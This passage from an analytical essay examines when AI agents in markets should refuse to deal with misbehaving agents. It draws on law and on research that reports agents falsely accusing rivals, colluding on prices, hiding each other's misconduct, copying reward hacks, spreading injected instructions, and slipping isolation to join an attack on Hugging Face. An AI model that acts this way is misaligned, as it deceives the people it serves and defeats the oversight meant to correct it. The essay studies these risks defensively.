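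Secondary refusal, which means refusing to deal with anyone who serves a blacklisted party, would give companies in agent markets an incentive to drop customers who pose even a small risk. Suppose a delivery firm earns $20 a month from carrying a supplier's flour and $2,000 a month from bakeries that use a blacklist. If the bakeries stop using the firm for a month whenever it serves a blacklisted supplier, the firm does better to drop any supplier with more than about a 1% chance of causing that loss. It would drop many honest suppliers before anyone had flagged them. To prevent this, a blacklist would have to state exactly which dealings are penalised and exempt firms that checked it before accepting an order.

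Targeted sanctions are meant to spare bystanders. After its sanctions on Iraq, the UN moved towards freezing the assets of named people and firms, banning their travel and restricting arms sales. Rodríguez and colleagues found no statistical evidence that UN sanctions raised mortality. That is encouraging, but their data also included older, broader UN sanctions, and a lack of evidence doesn't prove there was no harm.

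Targeting a firm can still hurt its workers. *The Sword and the Shield* (Ahn and Ludema, 2020) found that Russian companies targeted by US and EU sanctions after 2014 lost roughly a third of their employees compared with similar firms that weren't sanctioned. Even a precise sanctions list can have wide effects if banks respond by avoiding the whole country. In December 2022, the UN Security Council exempted humanitarian aid from its asset freezes, partly to reassure banks and aid groups that payments for aid were lawful. A blacklist of AI agents could likewise exempt food, medicine and emergency services, but the exemption would help only if companies trusted it enough to use it.

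### Essential services

A refusal does the most damage when the other side can't go elsewhere. The owner of a blacklisted flour supplier loses income, but someone whose agent can't order insulin may be in danger within days.

Suppose a patient's agent sends a pharmacy's agent a forged insurance document with an order for insulin. The pharmacy can reject the document, but the patient may never have seen it and still needs the insulin. The pharmacy could ask for payment in advance, check the prescription with the doctor, or have a pharmacist phone the patient. Each of these protects the pharmacy from the forgery and still lets the patient get the insulin.

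Laws on essential services often limit refusal in a similar way. EU law gives people who live legally in the EU a right to a basic payment account, though banks can refuse in cases such as money laundering. Many US states restrict when a utility may cut off a household in cold weather, even one that hasn't paid. These rules are written for people, so they would normally protect the patient rather than her agent. The pharmacy can stop dealing with the agent as long as the patient has another way to order.

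A patient whose agent is refused should be able to reach a person with the authority to complete the order. A web form that sends the patient back to the detector that flagged the agent wouldn't help. Staff time costs money, so a seller of ten-cent data services can't offer this for every refusal, but a pharmacy, bank or power company can.

### Stopping halfway

When an agent refuses can matter as much as whom it refuses. Suppose the bakery has promised a wedding cake and would lose $600 by canceling. On Monday, its agent can still choose another supplier. A flagged supplier has a 27% chance of being a cheat, so the agent should take the safer $150 deal.

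Now suppose the flag arrives on Friday, when no other supplier can deliver in time. Refusing means losing the $600. Going ahead brings in $200 if the supplier is honest and costs $1,600 if it is a cheat, because the bakery then loses the cake order as well. The average result is a loss of about $284, which is smaller than $600, so the agent should go ahead, even though refusing would have been right on Monday. It can try to reduce the risk first, such as by testing a sample that evening.

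The answer changes again if bad flour would make the guests ill. With the earlier $4,000 for their losses included, going ahead is worth about −$1,358, much worse than cancelling. Without a test, the bakery should cancel and tell the couple at once, so they have as much time as possible to find another cake.

In software, stopping halfway can be worse than finishing or never starting. If two agents are moving a shop's records to a new system and one stops partway, half the orders may be in each system. Anthropic's constitution for Claude gives the analogy of a surgeon, who should decline an operation they have doubts about beforehand rather than stop in the middle. Similarly, under US procurement rules, an agency may generally let an excluded contractor finish its existing contracts but may not extend them without a compelling reason.

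An agent that decides to withdraw should therefore look for a safe stopping point. The bakery's agent could pay for sound flour that has already arrived, cancel deliveries that haven't left the mill, and give the owner a record of what remains to be done. The exception is when every further step does harm. If the counterparty is copying customers' card numbers, the agent should cut off its access immediately, even if that leaves the work unfinished.

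### Continuing to deal also has victims

Supporters of refusal can argue that continuing to deal with misaligned agents also hurts people, and that those people are harder to identify than the people refusals hurt. A wrongly blacklisted supplier can complain, but when an agent's refusal saves a bakery from a bad delivery, the bakery and the customers who would have fallen ill never find out what they avoided.

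For a rough comparison using the earlier figures, suppose the 67 flagged suppliers, 18 of them cheats, each sell to a different bakery. Refusing them all saves the bakeries $20,700. But the 49 honest suppliers each lose a customer, and their 49 bakeries get a worse deal. At $50 a month for each supplier and bakery, those losses total $4,900 a month. If the bakeries would have dropped the cheats after one bad delivery anyway, the $20,700 is saved only once, and the losses exceed it after a little over four months.

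| What the comparison includes | Months until refusal costs more than it saves |
|---|---|
| Losses to bakeries and honest suppliers | 4.2 |
| The same, but other suppliers gain what the honest ones lose | 8.4 |
| Losses to bakeries, honest suppliers and customers who would fall ill | 18.9 |

Refusing at first is clearly worthwhile in all three cases, even after counting the honest suppliers' losses, but keeping up the refusal for years without checking the flag is not. The comparison leaves out any deterrent effect, which would favour longer refusals, and workers' losses from changing jobs, which would favour shorter ones.

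### What to tell the people who pay

Both owners need to know about a refusal before they can correct it. The bakery's agent should tell the baker which offer it declined, what the evidence was, and how much the refusal cost. It could do this in a weekly summary instead of interrupting her each time. For example, it might report that it refused one supplier because of an unconfirmed flag, paid $50 more elsewhere, and can request a laboratory test if she wants to try that supplier again. For an urgent or unusual order, it should ask her before refusing, while she still has time to choose.

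The supplier's owner should get a message too, preferably through a contact that her agent doesn't control, because an agent that forged a certificate may also delete complaints about it. The message should give the reason for the refusal, state whether it covers one order or all future ones, and name a person who can look at a corrected document. If the agent was hijacked, the message may be the first sign its owner gets. Sometimes the message should say less, such as when a fraud investigator needs time to preserve evidence, but the baker should still know why her flour costs more this week.

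## How refusals can be used against competitors

When a flour supplier is blacklisted, the accuser may be a rival mill. If a hundred bakeries switch from the supplier to that mill, the mill gains $5,000 a month in profit. Even if only one false accusation in ten succeeds and the bakeries return after a month, each false accusation is worth $500 on average, and making one may cost nothing.

### Agents that reported their rivals

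In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) tested whether AI agents would accuse competitors in this way. They built three simulated environments, told the agents the rules of each, and let them report each other for breaking those rules.

- **Advertising:** Between 16 and 64 agents wrote social media posts to promote products. Each of 64 simulated users voted for a favourite post. The rules, adapted from Meta's, banned deceptive claims and discrimination, among other things.
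- **Chatbots:** Pairs of agents answered the same request, and five simulated users chose the better answer. The rules, adapted from OpenAI's, banned harmful content and privacy violations.
- **Fishing:** Between 4 and 20 agents decided how many fish to take from a shared lake. The fish bred, but overfishing could wipe them out. The rules, adapted from a United Nations code, required sustainable fishing and honest reports of catches.

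Half of the agents in each environment were good and half were bad. Ye and Steinhardt created some of the bad agents by fine-tuning a model, which means training it further, on insecure code and bad advice. None of this material was related to markets or reporting. They trained the matching good agents on secure code and good advice. They gave other bad agents no such training but instructed them to win at all costs. In some cases, they also hinted or said outright that the agent should get its competitors removed.

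At first, a single report was enough to remove an agent, which then earned nothing for the rest of the 15 rounds. In advertising and chatbots, the fine-tuned bad agents made a much larger share of false reports than the good agents, although nobody had trained or told them to do this. Some wrote down their motive, including one that reported the seller of a competing product because "it's always good to eliminate competition". In both environments, the single-report rule removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones.

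In fishing, the fine-tuned bad agents' reports were mostly accurate. Ye and Steinhardt attribute the difference to self-interest. An advertiser gains from losing any competitor, honest or not, while a fisher gains most from losing those that overfish, which are also the ones breaking the rules. The flour market is more like advertising, because a mill gains customers whenever a rival closes. Agents told to win at all costs filed false reports in fishing too, and removed most of the agents within three rounds.

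A second model, GPT-OSS-120B, behaved similarly after the same fine-tuning. Increasing the training data from 10,000 to 20,000 examples also led to more false reports, but the number of competitors made no clear difference.

The count of false reports is probably somewhat too high. Ye and Steinhardt used an AI model to decide who had broken a rule, and it missed between a fifth and a quarter of the offenders that a more expensive AI judge found, so some reports counted as false may have been true. In the chatbot environment, the instructions also told agents, in a single sentence, to think about their leaderboard position and about reporting their last opponent. That may have suggested a link between the two, although the good agents received the same sentence.

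### Five ways to handle a report

Removing every accused agent was the first of five mechanisms that Ye and Steinhardt compared:

| Mechanism | What the platform does with a report |
|---|---|
| Naive | Removes the accused agent |
| Checked | Has a small AI model examine the accused agent's recent actions, and removes the agent only if the model finds a clear violation |
| Backfire | Does the same, but removes the reporter if the report fails the check |
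| RepVote | Gives more weight to reporters with good records, and runs a check once the reports against an agent carry enough weight |
| EscRepVote | Does the same as RepVote, but each false report harms the reporter's record more than the one before |

Under Checked, an agent whose false report fails can try again in the next round without penalty. Backfire stops this, but an honest agent that makes one mistake gets the same penalty as a saboteur.

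RepVote gives each agent a reliability score, *ρ*:

*ρ* = (*α* + *v*) / (*α* + *β* + *v* + *f*)

Here *v* is the number of the agent's reports that passed the check and *f* is the number that failed. Ye and Steinhardt set *α* to 2 and *β* to 1, so a new agent starts with a score of 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's score to a total for the accused agent, and the platform runs a check when that total reaches 2/3. A new agent can therefore trigger a check with a single report, while an agent with a poor record has to report repeatedly or needs other agents to report the accused too.

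EscRepVote makes false reports increasingly expensive:

*ρ* = (*α* + *v*) / (*α* + *β* + *v* + *k*(1 + 2 + … + *f*))

With *k* set to 3, the first false report counts as three, the second as six and the third as nine. Suppose the rival mill joins the platform and files only false reports. Its score falls as follows:

| False reports so far | Score under RepVote | Score under EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|
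| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.10 |

After two false reports, the platform would need two more reports from agents with this score to run a check under RepVote, and four under EscRepVote.

A more careful mill could protect its score by mixing in true reports. To make ten false reports and still end with a score of at least 2/3, it would need 20 true reports under RepVote but 330 under EscRepVote. It might find 20 real violations, but finding 330 would be much harder.

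But honest agents also make mistakes, and the penalty in EscRepVote keeps growing. Suppose one in ten of an honest bakery's reports is wrong. Its score would be about 0.36 after 100 reports and 0.06 after 1,000, so the platform would eventually almost ignore it. Under RepVote, its score would stay near 0.9. The simulations were too short for this to matter much, but a permanent market would need to let old mistakes expire.

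### No mechanism worked best everywhere

Ye and Steinhardt tested every mechanism in 12 settings, which combined the three environments with four kinds of bad agent. They scored each mechanism on how well it removed bad agents while sparing good ones. A score of 1 is no better than removing agents at random, and higher is better. The first three columns of scores are for the fine-tuned bad agents:

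| Mechanism | Advertising | Chatbots | Fishing | Lowest score in 12 settings | Settings in which it was best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 0.74 | 0 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | 0.92 | 2 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 0.72 | 5 |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 | 1.25 | 1 |
| EscRepVote | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 | 1.77 | 4 |

EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of the 12 settings. Backfire came first more often, but only against agents whose instructions encouraged them to misuse reports. Those agents made so many false accusations that the platform could use the accusations to catch them. Against the fine-tuned chatbots, Backfire did worse than chance because it also removed good agents for honest mistakes. A platform that doesn't know what kind of bad agents it will face would do better with EscRepVote. EscRepVote also needed less checking than Checked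 in eight of the 12 settings.

Each of these agents was either good or bad, while real agents may behave well in most deals and badly in a few. Nobody tried to fool the model that did the checking, and the only penalty was permanent removal. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that future systems could use milder penalties and take into account whether the reporter competes with the agent it accuses.

A platform could also require a deposit from reporters. If the check wrongly upholds one false report in ten, the rival mill gains an average of $500 from filing one. A deposit of about $556, which the mill would lose if the check rejected its report, would cancel that gain. But an honest bakery gains little from warning others about a forger, and if the check also wrongly rejects one true report in ten, the bakery would lose an average of $56 per warning. Deposits therefore make more sense for reports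 by competitors than for reports by customers.

### New names and fake accusers

Agents in these simulations could not return under new names. If they could, the rival mill could raise its EscRepVote score from 0.17 back to 0.67 just by taking a new identity. Agents can use this tactic, called whitewashing, to escape a record of false accusations as easily as one of bad deliveries.

The mill could also run several identities at the same time, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Ten fake bakeries could accuse the same supplier, meeting any requirement for a second report, and then praise the mill that controls them. They could build good records by trading with each other. If identities are easy to create, the number of accusers is weak evidence that an accusation is true.

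Buyers can protect themselves by distrusting newcomers, but this harms honest newcomers. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models people who repeatedly deal with strangers and can change their names. Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established players until they have earned a reputation. A cheat who takes a new name has to accept this treatment again. If established players treated newcomers well, cheats would pose as newcomers. The paper proves that no other equilibrium in the model supports much more cooperation than this one.

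The dues can be very high. Starting again must cost a flour supplier about $936 to deter it from a forgery that would gain it $800 and has a 90% chance of detection. Newcomers that paid this by trading without profit would need four and a half years at the earlier discount rate. An entry fee of $936 would deter the forgery equally well, but it would keep out any honest supplier that expected to earn less than about $47 a month.

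*Cheap Pseudonyms*, a set of slides on this problem, includes payments for identities and commitments to a single identity as alternatives to distrusting newcomers. A refundable bond is a gentler kind of payment because an honest supplier eventually gets its money back. For the commitment, a registry gives each owner one name for a particular market and won't replace it. Buyers can then trust newcomers more, because a newcomer can't be a past cheater using a new name. The registry can keep the owner's real name secret from other traders.

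A registry of AI agents has to limit how many identities each owner can have, since one owner can create thousands of agents. It also has to detect owners who set up new companies or use someone else's name. An identity with a long, clean record becomes worth stealing or buying, so customers should reassess an agent when it changes owners.

Mao and colleagues describe ERC-8183, a standard that developers proposed in March 2026 for deals between agents. It could update the portable reputation that the draft ERC-8004 standard would give each agent. That would make an honest record more valuable, but a false accusation could carry over between platforms just as easily.

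*AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes keeping a separate record for each type of work, because an agent that is good at fixing software bugs may be bad at checking security. By the same reasoning, a mill's record of good deliveries is little evidence that it accuses its competitors honestly. Agents would also put up collateral, and those without a history could, for example, make a larger deposit, take on low-risk tasks or demonstrate their work. The proposal is untested and leaves open how much to require of newcomers.

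### Retaliation against honest reporters

Honest agents may also stay silent because they fear revenge. If the bakery reports a mill for forgery, the mill can report the bakery for late payment, even if the bakery paid on time. Buyers who expect this will leave good ratings or none, so the mill's record will look better than it should.

Websites for human traders have had this problem for years. In 2008, eBay stopped letting sellers give buyers negative ratings, partly because sellers had used them to punish complaints. Since 2014, Airbnb has hidden a guest's and host's reviews of each other until both have written one or the deadline has passed, so neither can answer a bad review with another. A platform for AI agents could copy either rule, but a mill could still retaliate after a later deal or through a fake customer.

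A threat alone may silence an honest reporter. In fishing, some of Ye and Steinhardt's fine-tuned bad agents pressured competitors by threatening to report them. The platform never told agents who had reported them, so they had little opportunity for revenge. But such secrecy makes it harder for an honest supplier to show that its accuser is a rival. The platform could instead withhold the accuser's name but disclose the evidence and whether the accuser is a competitor.

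### From shared warnings to price-fixing

A blacklist can also harm competition without anyone making a false accusation. Suppose five mills agree to raise the price of flour and a sixth keeps selling at the old price. If the five can persuade bakeries or grain suppliers to refuse to deal with the sixth, they can force it to join them or close. Organising a joint refusal requires much the same things as fixing a price: a way to communicate, an agreement on what members will do, and a penalty for breaking it.

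The agents that set minimum prices in Anthropic's pricing game reached such an agreement on their own. They all paid the same wholesale price, so competition should have pushed their selling prices down towards it. But in the first round, one agent wrote in the private channel that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and offered to coordinate who would serve which part of the market.

Even without any direct communication, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny by reading them on a public board. Anthropic's researchers describe this as collusion, but honest competitors match prices too, so identical prices alone are weak evidence of it. A platform that lets agents exchange fraud warnings but not private messages would remove the easiest way to collude, but agents could still coordinate through anything they can all see.

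### US law on boycotts

The Sherman Act, the main US competition law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing between competitors, as illegal *per se*, meaning they don't consider whether the agreements had good effects. For most other agreements, courts apply the "rule of reason" and examine the actual effect on competition. The cases below are about people and firms, but they would presumably also matter to firms that refuse deals through AI agents.

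In *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. Federal Trade Commission* (1941), the US Supreme Court considered a boycott whose organisers said they were punishing wrongdoers. The guild's 176 members made women's clothes and objected to manufacturers who sold cheaper copies of their designs. No patent or copyright protected the designs, but the guild called the copying "style piracy". Its members refused to supply shops that sold copies. The guild sent them red cards naming uncooperative shops and white cards naming cooperative ones. About 12,000 retailers signed agreements to cooperate, more than half of them only because of threats.

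To enforce these rules, the guild sent shoppers to inspect stores, audited its members' accounts and fined members who sold to a shop listed on a red card. It had tribunals to decide whether a dress was a copy, and others to hear appeals. Some textile makers joined in with a form of secondary refusal, supplying clothing manufacturers only if they agreed to sell exclusively to cooperating shops.

The boycott also seems to have worked. According to Columbia Law School's *A Lost Story of Fashion Week*, it reduced the copying of dresses in the $16.75 price range by 75%. The guild had several features that Hadfield and Weingast consider necessary for a joint boycott, including a register of protected designs and tribunals to settle doubtful cases. But it lacked neutral judges, because the designers controlled the body that their competitors answered to.

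The Supreme Court ruled against the guild. It objected that the guild had set up a private government with its own rules and courts, and held that evidence that the boycott was reasonable did not need to be heard. Even if copying had been illegal in every state, the manufacturers could not have combined to suppress it this way. The guild also regulated matters unrelated to copying, such as its members' discounts and the days on which shops held special sales. Anyone who runs a blacklist of AI agents might likewise be tempted to use it for purposes unrelated to misalignment.

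*Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963) was about the exchange's refusal to let its members keep private telephone lines to two securities firms in Dallas. Harold Silver ran the firms, which relied on the lines. In 1959, without warning Silver, the exchange ordered its members to disconnect them. He wrote, telephoned and travelled to New York to ask why, but the exchange told him that it never disclosed its reasons. One of his firms soon stopped operating, and the other shrank.

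The Supreme Court called this a group boycott that would normally be illegal. Under a different law, stock exchanges were expected to police their own markets, which could have justified some refusals. But that law could not justify this one, because the exchange had given Silver no explanation and no chance to answer. The Court therefore didn't consider whether the exchange's reasons were good. It pointed out that hearings discourage unsupported accusations and often prevent mistakes. These are also good reasons to offer hearings to the owners of blacklisted agents.

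However, whether a boycott or exclusion is legal doesn't depend only on whether there was a fair hearing. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985), about 100 office-supply shops ran a cooperative to buy goods together. They expelled one member, Pacific, without an explanation or hearing. Pacific could still buy from the cooperative at the same prices, but it lost its share of the profits, which had been about $10,000 in 1978. The US Supreme Court held that *Silver* had depended on the special law about stock exchanges. An expulsion like this one would be illegal *per se* only if the cooperative had market power or controlled something that its competitors needed. Otherwise, courts should apply the rule of reason.

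These decisions suggest that the legal risk depends a lot on who runs a blacklist and how much power they have. If large mills use one to shut out a cheaper mill, it looks much like the guild's red cards, even if the cheaper mill did forge a certificate. If a few small bakeries share warnings about a forger, they are not trying to weaken a competitor, so a court would be more likely to weigh the benefits against the harm. The risk grows if most bakeries join, or if no supplier can survive being blacklisted.

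### The position in the European Union

EU law is also strict about competitors who jointly exclude someone for breaking the law. In 2009, the Slovak competition authority found that three large banks had agreed to close the accounts of Akcenta, a Czech firm that exchanged currencies for customers in Slovakia and needed bank accounts to operate. The authority concluded that the banks were unhappy about losing profits to Akcenta, and fined them about €10.2 million in total.

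In *Protimonopolný úrad Slovenskej republiky v Slovenská sporiteľňa a.s.* (2013), one of the banks argued that Akcenta had no licence and was therefore operating illegally. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that this was irrelevant, because the purpose of the banks' agreement was to restrict competition and because public authorities, not private firms, were responsible for enforcing the rules.

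The banks also had an excuse that operators of a blacklist might use. According to a presentation on the case by Michaela Nosa, the banks claimed they had met only to protect their clients and to tell each other that Akcenta was operating illegally. Evidence from raids on their offices showed otherwise. Together the banks held 56% of the current account market, so Akcenta had few good alternatives.

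The bank also argued that the employee who attended the meeting had no authority to make an agreement. The Court of Justice rejected this too, because firms rarely give anyone formal permission to break the law. A firm whose AI agent joins an illegal boycott may find it just as hard to avoid responsibility by saying it never told the agent to join.

### When many copies refuse the same supplier

A bakery that decides by itself to stop buying from a supplier takes much less legal risk. US law generally lets a firm choose its trading partners, with exceptions such as for some monopolists. The bakery can stop buying because of a failed laboratory test, or even a rumour, as long as it doesn't agree with other bakeries to do the same.

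Using a shared list can turn separate decisions into a joint one. In *Silver*, the exchange's members had promised, when they joined, to obey its orders. Although that promise predated the dispute with Silver, the US Supreme Court held that disconnecting him was a collective act. If bakeries promise in advance to refuse everyone on a blacklist, they can't easily claim that each refusal was independent. A list would be safer if it provided only evidence, such as a laboratory's statement that a certificate is forged, and left each bakery's agent to decide how to respond. The agent should also record its reasons when it decides.

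Even this precaution may not produce independent decisions if the bakeries use the same model. When Anthropic asked agents to write short stories without giving them a topic, several in different runs chose the same title, "The Cartographer's Last Commission". A hundred copies of one model that read the same report about a supplier could likewise all refuse it on the same day without communicating, and the supplier would lose as much as in an organised boycott.

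US courts generally don't treat similar behaviour by itself as proof of an agreement, so the bakeries might not have broken the law. The case would be harder if the model's developer had programmed it to refuse certain suppliers and the bakeries had chosen it for that reason. Choosing the model would then resemble the promise the exchange's members made. None of the cases above involved decision-makers that were copies of each other, and it is unclear how a court would treat such copies.

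Developers can reduce the problem by letting users decide on severe refusals, which the argument from loyalty also supports. A platform can watch for many agents refusing the same supplier within a few hours and have a person check the evidence. A different model could also check it.

### Agents that protect each other

Agents may also fail to refuse when they should, and might keep dealing with a bad agent or hide its misconduct for profit. Some of Ye and Steinhardt's fine-tuned fishing agents proposed secret deals to overfish, and partners in such a deal would have no reason to report each other. Chishti and colleagues warn that an agent could also arrange false approvals with the verifier of its work.

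Favouritism could happen without any deal. Language models that grade text tend to prefer their own writing, so a model might also be too lenient when judging another copy's work. If it excuses forged certificates from its own copies but reports those from other models, suppliers will have a reason to switch to the model that most buyers use. A platform can test for this by showing a model identical evidence about two suppliers and changing only the name of the model each supplier uses.

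Random assignment makes such arrangements harder. Chishti and colleagues suggest choosing verifiers at random and having others check their work independently. Ye and Steinhardt suggest that a platform could occasionally require each agent to review another chosen at random. An agent could then no longer protect its partners just by staying silent, though it could still lie in its review. A competitor assigned to review an honest supplier would also have a new opportunity to accuse it falsely.

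## Whether rule-breaking spreads through contact

The bakery's agent might also learn cheating from a bad supplier or start following the supplier's instructions, then spread the behavior to other agents. Honest agents would then have a reason to avoid all contact with a rule-breaker, even when the deal itself was safe.

Misconduct could spread in three ways. A message could contain hidden instructions that hijack the agent reading it. An agent could copy misconduct that it sees go unpunished. A cheating rival could take so much business that honest competitors start cheating to keep up. Being misled, as in Anthropic's test with a lying scout, is a separate problem, because the misled agent doesn't go on to lie to others.

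### Instructions that pass between agents

Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, tested whether instructions can spread between AI agents that have not met before. Two agents briefly exchanged messages, then lost all memory of the conversation except what they had saved in files. One agent's message asked the other to do something, such as advertise a cryptocurrency or run an unknown program, and to pass the request on. If the other agent agreed, it then met a new agent. The researchers had used an automated search to find wording that spread well.

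Agents that had copied the request into their own standing instructions infected the next agent 55% of the time. Those that had saved it in an ordinary file did so 17% of the time, mostly because they never tried. If each meeting passes on the request with probability *p*, the request spreads when an infected agent meets more than 1/*p* others, so two meetings are enough at 55%.

Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions almost completely stopped the spread. Some warned agents even persuaded infected ones to delete the request, which would have been impossible if they had refused all contact. Agents were also more suspicious when they thought they were on a social network. Papadopoulos and colleagues found no very successful self-spreading ideas on Moltbook, a real social network for agents, and consider the risk real but currently limited.

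In a less controlled setting, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email, a chat server and persistent files for *Agents of Chaos*. Twenty researchers spent two weeks interacting with the agents, often trying to mislead them. One researcher persuaded an agent, Ash, to help write a "constitution" for the server. Ash saved a link to the document, and the researcher later added harmful rules to it, disguised as holidays. Ash obeyed them and tried to talk other agents into shutting down. It also sent the link to another agent, Jarvis, without being told to, which gave the researcher a possible way to control Jarvis too.

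In another case, a researcher posing as Ash's owner invented an emergency, and Ash emailed a false accusation to all its contacts. A false blacklist entry could spread the same way.

Other agents resisted. One refused every attempt to make it broadcast hidden instructions. An agent called Doug noticed that a researcher had sent it and another agent, Mira, the same suspicious request to move files. Mira had complied, but agreed to stop after Doug warned it. Later, someone emailed both agents, claiming to be their real owner and saying an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. They rightly rejected the claim, but they checked it by asking whoever was using one of those accounts, and each treated the other's agreement as confirmation. These are single cases, so they show what can happen but not how often.

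### Copying a cheat

The strongest evidence that agents copy misconduct comes from *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), which reports 17 experiments with six models and about 20,000 agents. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. An honest agent could submit a correct program anyway or report the faulty test. A cheating agent wrote code to pass the faulty test, which its instructions forbade. This is a form of reward hacking, or getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading.

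In some conditions, agents could read a record of their teammates' programs, usually with a label that said whether the system had accepted each one. The results below are for one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. They come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little:

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
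| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat and a warning from an honest agent | 82% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 34% |
| An unlabelled cheat and a warning from an honest agent | 20% |

Rejecting a cheat reduced copying but didn't prevent it. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them cheated too. Vaid suggests that agents copy cheats because an "accepted" label implies that the cheat is allowed, and because the cheat shows how to pass a test that honest work can't. A rejection removes the apparent permission, but the agent has still seen the method.

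This is a problem for using refusal as quarantine. The bakery's agent may have to examine a forged certificate before deciding to decline the deal, and by then it has seen how the forgery works. If a café later asks the bakery for an allergen certificate it doesn't have, its agent might forge one the same way. Declining the flour wouldn't remove that risk. A blacklist could, if the agent checked it before opening the certificate, but some other agent would have had to examine the forgery first.

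Vaid also tested whether agents would cheat again on a new problem with an empty record. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of those that hadn't. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap was smaller, at 39% compared with 32%. Vaid didn't test whether a rejected cheat carries over to new problems in this way.

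Vaid tested how far one cheat could spread in networks of 256 agents, each of which could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On one problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over the next three rounds. Of those with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents held the share at 12%. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depended heavily on the task.

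Whether cheating spreads also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained small models until they learned to cheat on programming tests, then showed those models' work to other models. After seeing five examples from one of the cheating models, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated 74% of the time, Claude Opus 5 16% and GPT-5.5 0.2%. But when GPT-5.5 saw ten examples, failed at first and got to try again, it cheated on about 25% of the problems.

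Hu and colleagues also worked out when a rare cheat becomes more common. Each agent reads *k* earlier programs that passed the tests. Let *θ* be the chance that it cheats successfully if exactly one of them is a cheat, and *u* the chance that it passes honestly if none is. From one round to the next, the share of cheats is multiplied by about

*R* = *kθ* / *u*

If agents read five programs and *θ* is 10%, an 80% success rate for honest attempts gives an *R* of 0.63, so cheating dies out. A 25% success rate gives an *R* of 2, so cheating doubles each round. In the experiments, honest programs usually crowded out the cheats, except on hard problems. By analogy, forged certificates should spread more easily where real ones are hard to get, and speeding up the laboratory might do more to stop them than extending the blacklist.

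### Teammates and strangers

The agents in these experiments were teammates working on the same problem, so one agent's program was a ready-made answer for another. A buyer, such as a bakery dealing with a flour supplier, has less use for the seller's forgery and more reason to be suspicious of it.

One of Vaid's tests comes closer to contact between strangers. Agents working alone saw a cheat that worked, with no indication of who had written it. The share that cheated rose from 4 in 60 (about 7%) to 12 in 60 (20%), a much smaller increase than the jump to 94% in teams.

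Agents in a market can still get the impression that rule-breaking is tolerated, which is what made copying so common in teams. If a platform leaves a "verified" badge on a supplier that everyone knows forged its certificate, other suppliers may conclude that the platform tolerates forgery. The purchasing assistants that Okamoto and colleagues tested reacted similarly to news that another company had escaped an audit. Removing the badge quickly may therefore prevent more copying than one buyer privately refusing to deal with the supplier. The platform should also avoid publishing the details of a forgery, though the accused supplier's owner still needs to see them.

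A July 2026 incident shows how hard it is to tell whether agents copy each other's cheating or share a tendency to cheat. Agents in an OpenAI test of hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that roughly 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 of them joined the attack.

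Some agents cited what their peers were doing as a reason to continue. But Anderson points out in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. Many had tasks they couldn't complete honestly. Contact helped them act together, but the incident doesn't show how many would have behaved well without it. Copies of one model can also misbehave together because they face the same situation. In an Anthropic game where agents could talk to each other, they all settled on the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same moment.

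### Pressure from a cheating rival

Suppose an honest mill charges $500 for flour that costs it $450 to produce and test. A rival skips the test, saves $60 and charges $440. The honest mill can't match that price without losing money, so it has to skip the test too, find buyers who care about the test, or close. The two mills may never have exchanged a message, so refusing contact wouldn't help.

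Experiments suggest that agents can learn to deceive when deception wins business. In the bidding contests in *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents already deceived in more than 84% of cases, and permission to deceive led them to fabricate more but not to win more often. Agents that could adapt became better at deceiving. According to *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026), bidding agents that reflected on their results and rewrote their own instructions learned to misrepresent their abilities and won more contracts.

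Agents that cheat may also get more work because their results look better. Hu and colleagues had an agent assign programming tasks to four others. Several of the models tested in the assigning role gave more work to an agent that cheated on tests than to an honest version of the same agent.

It is less clear that more pressure produces more deception. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) put simulated sellers under pressure from a price war, higher platform fees or debt. When only reputation restrained them, sellers deceived buyers about equally often under all three pressures. Adding warrants, a form of guarantee, nearly eliminated deception under debt and higher fees. Buyers who want honest sellers to survive may therefore do better to demand guarantees from every seller than to boycott those they catch deceiving buyers.

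Training agents to resist hostile agents can make them misbehave themselves. Anderson describes how Claude lied, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds in a simulated business competition. Anthropic attributed this to training in business tasks and in resisting hostile agents. When Anthropic left that training out of a later model, the behaviour disappeared.

### Protection without refusing the deal

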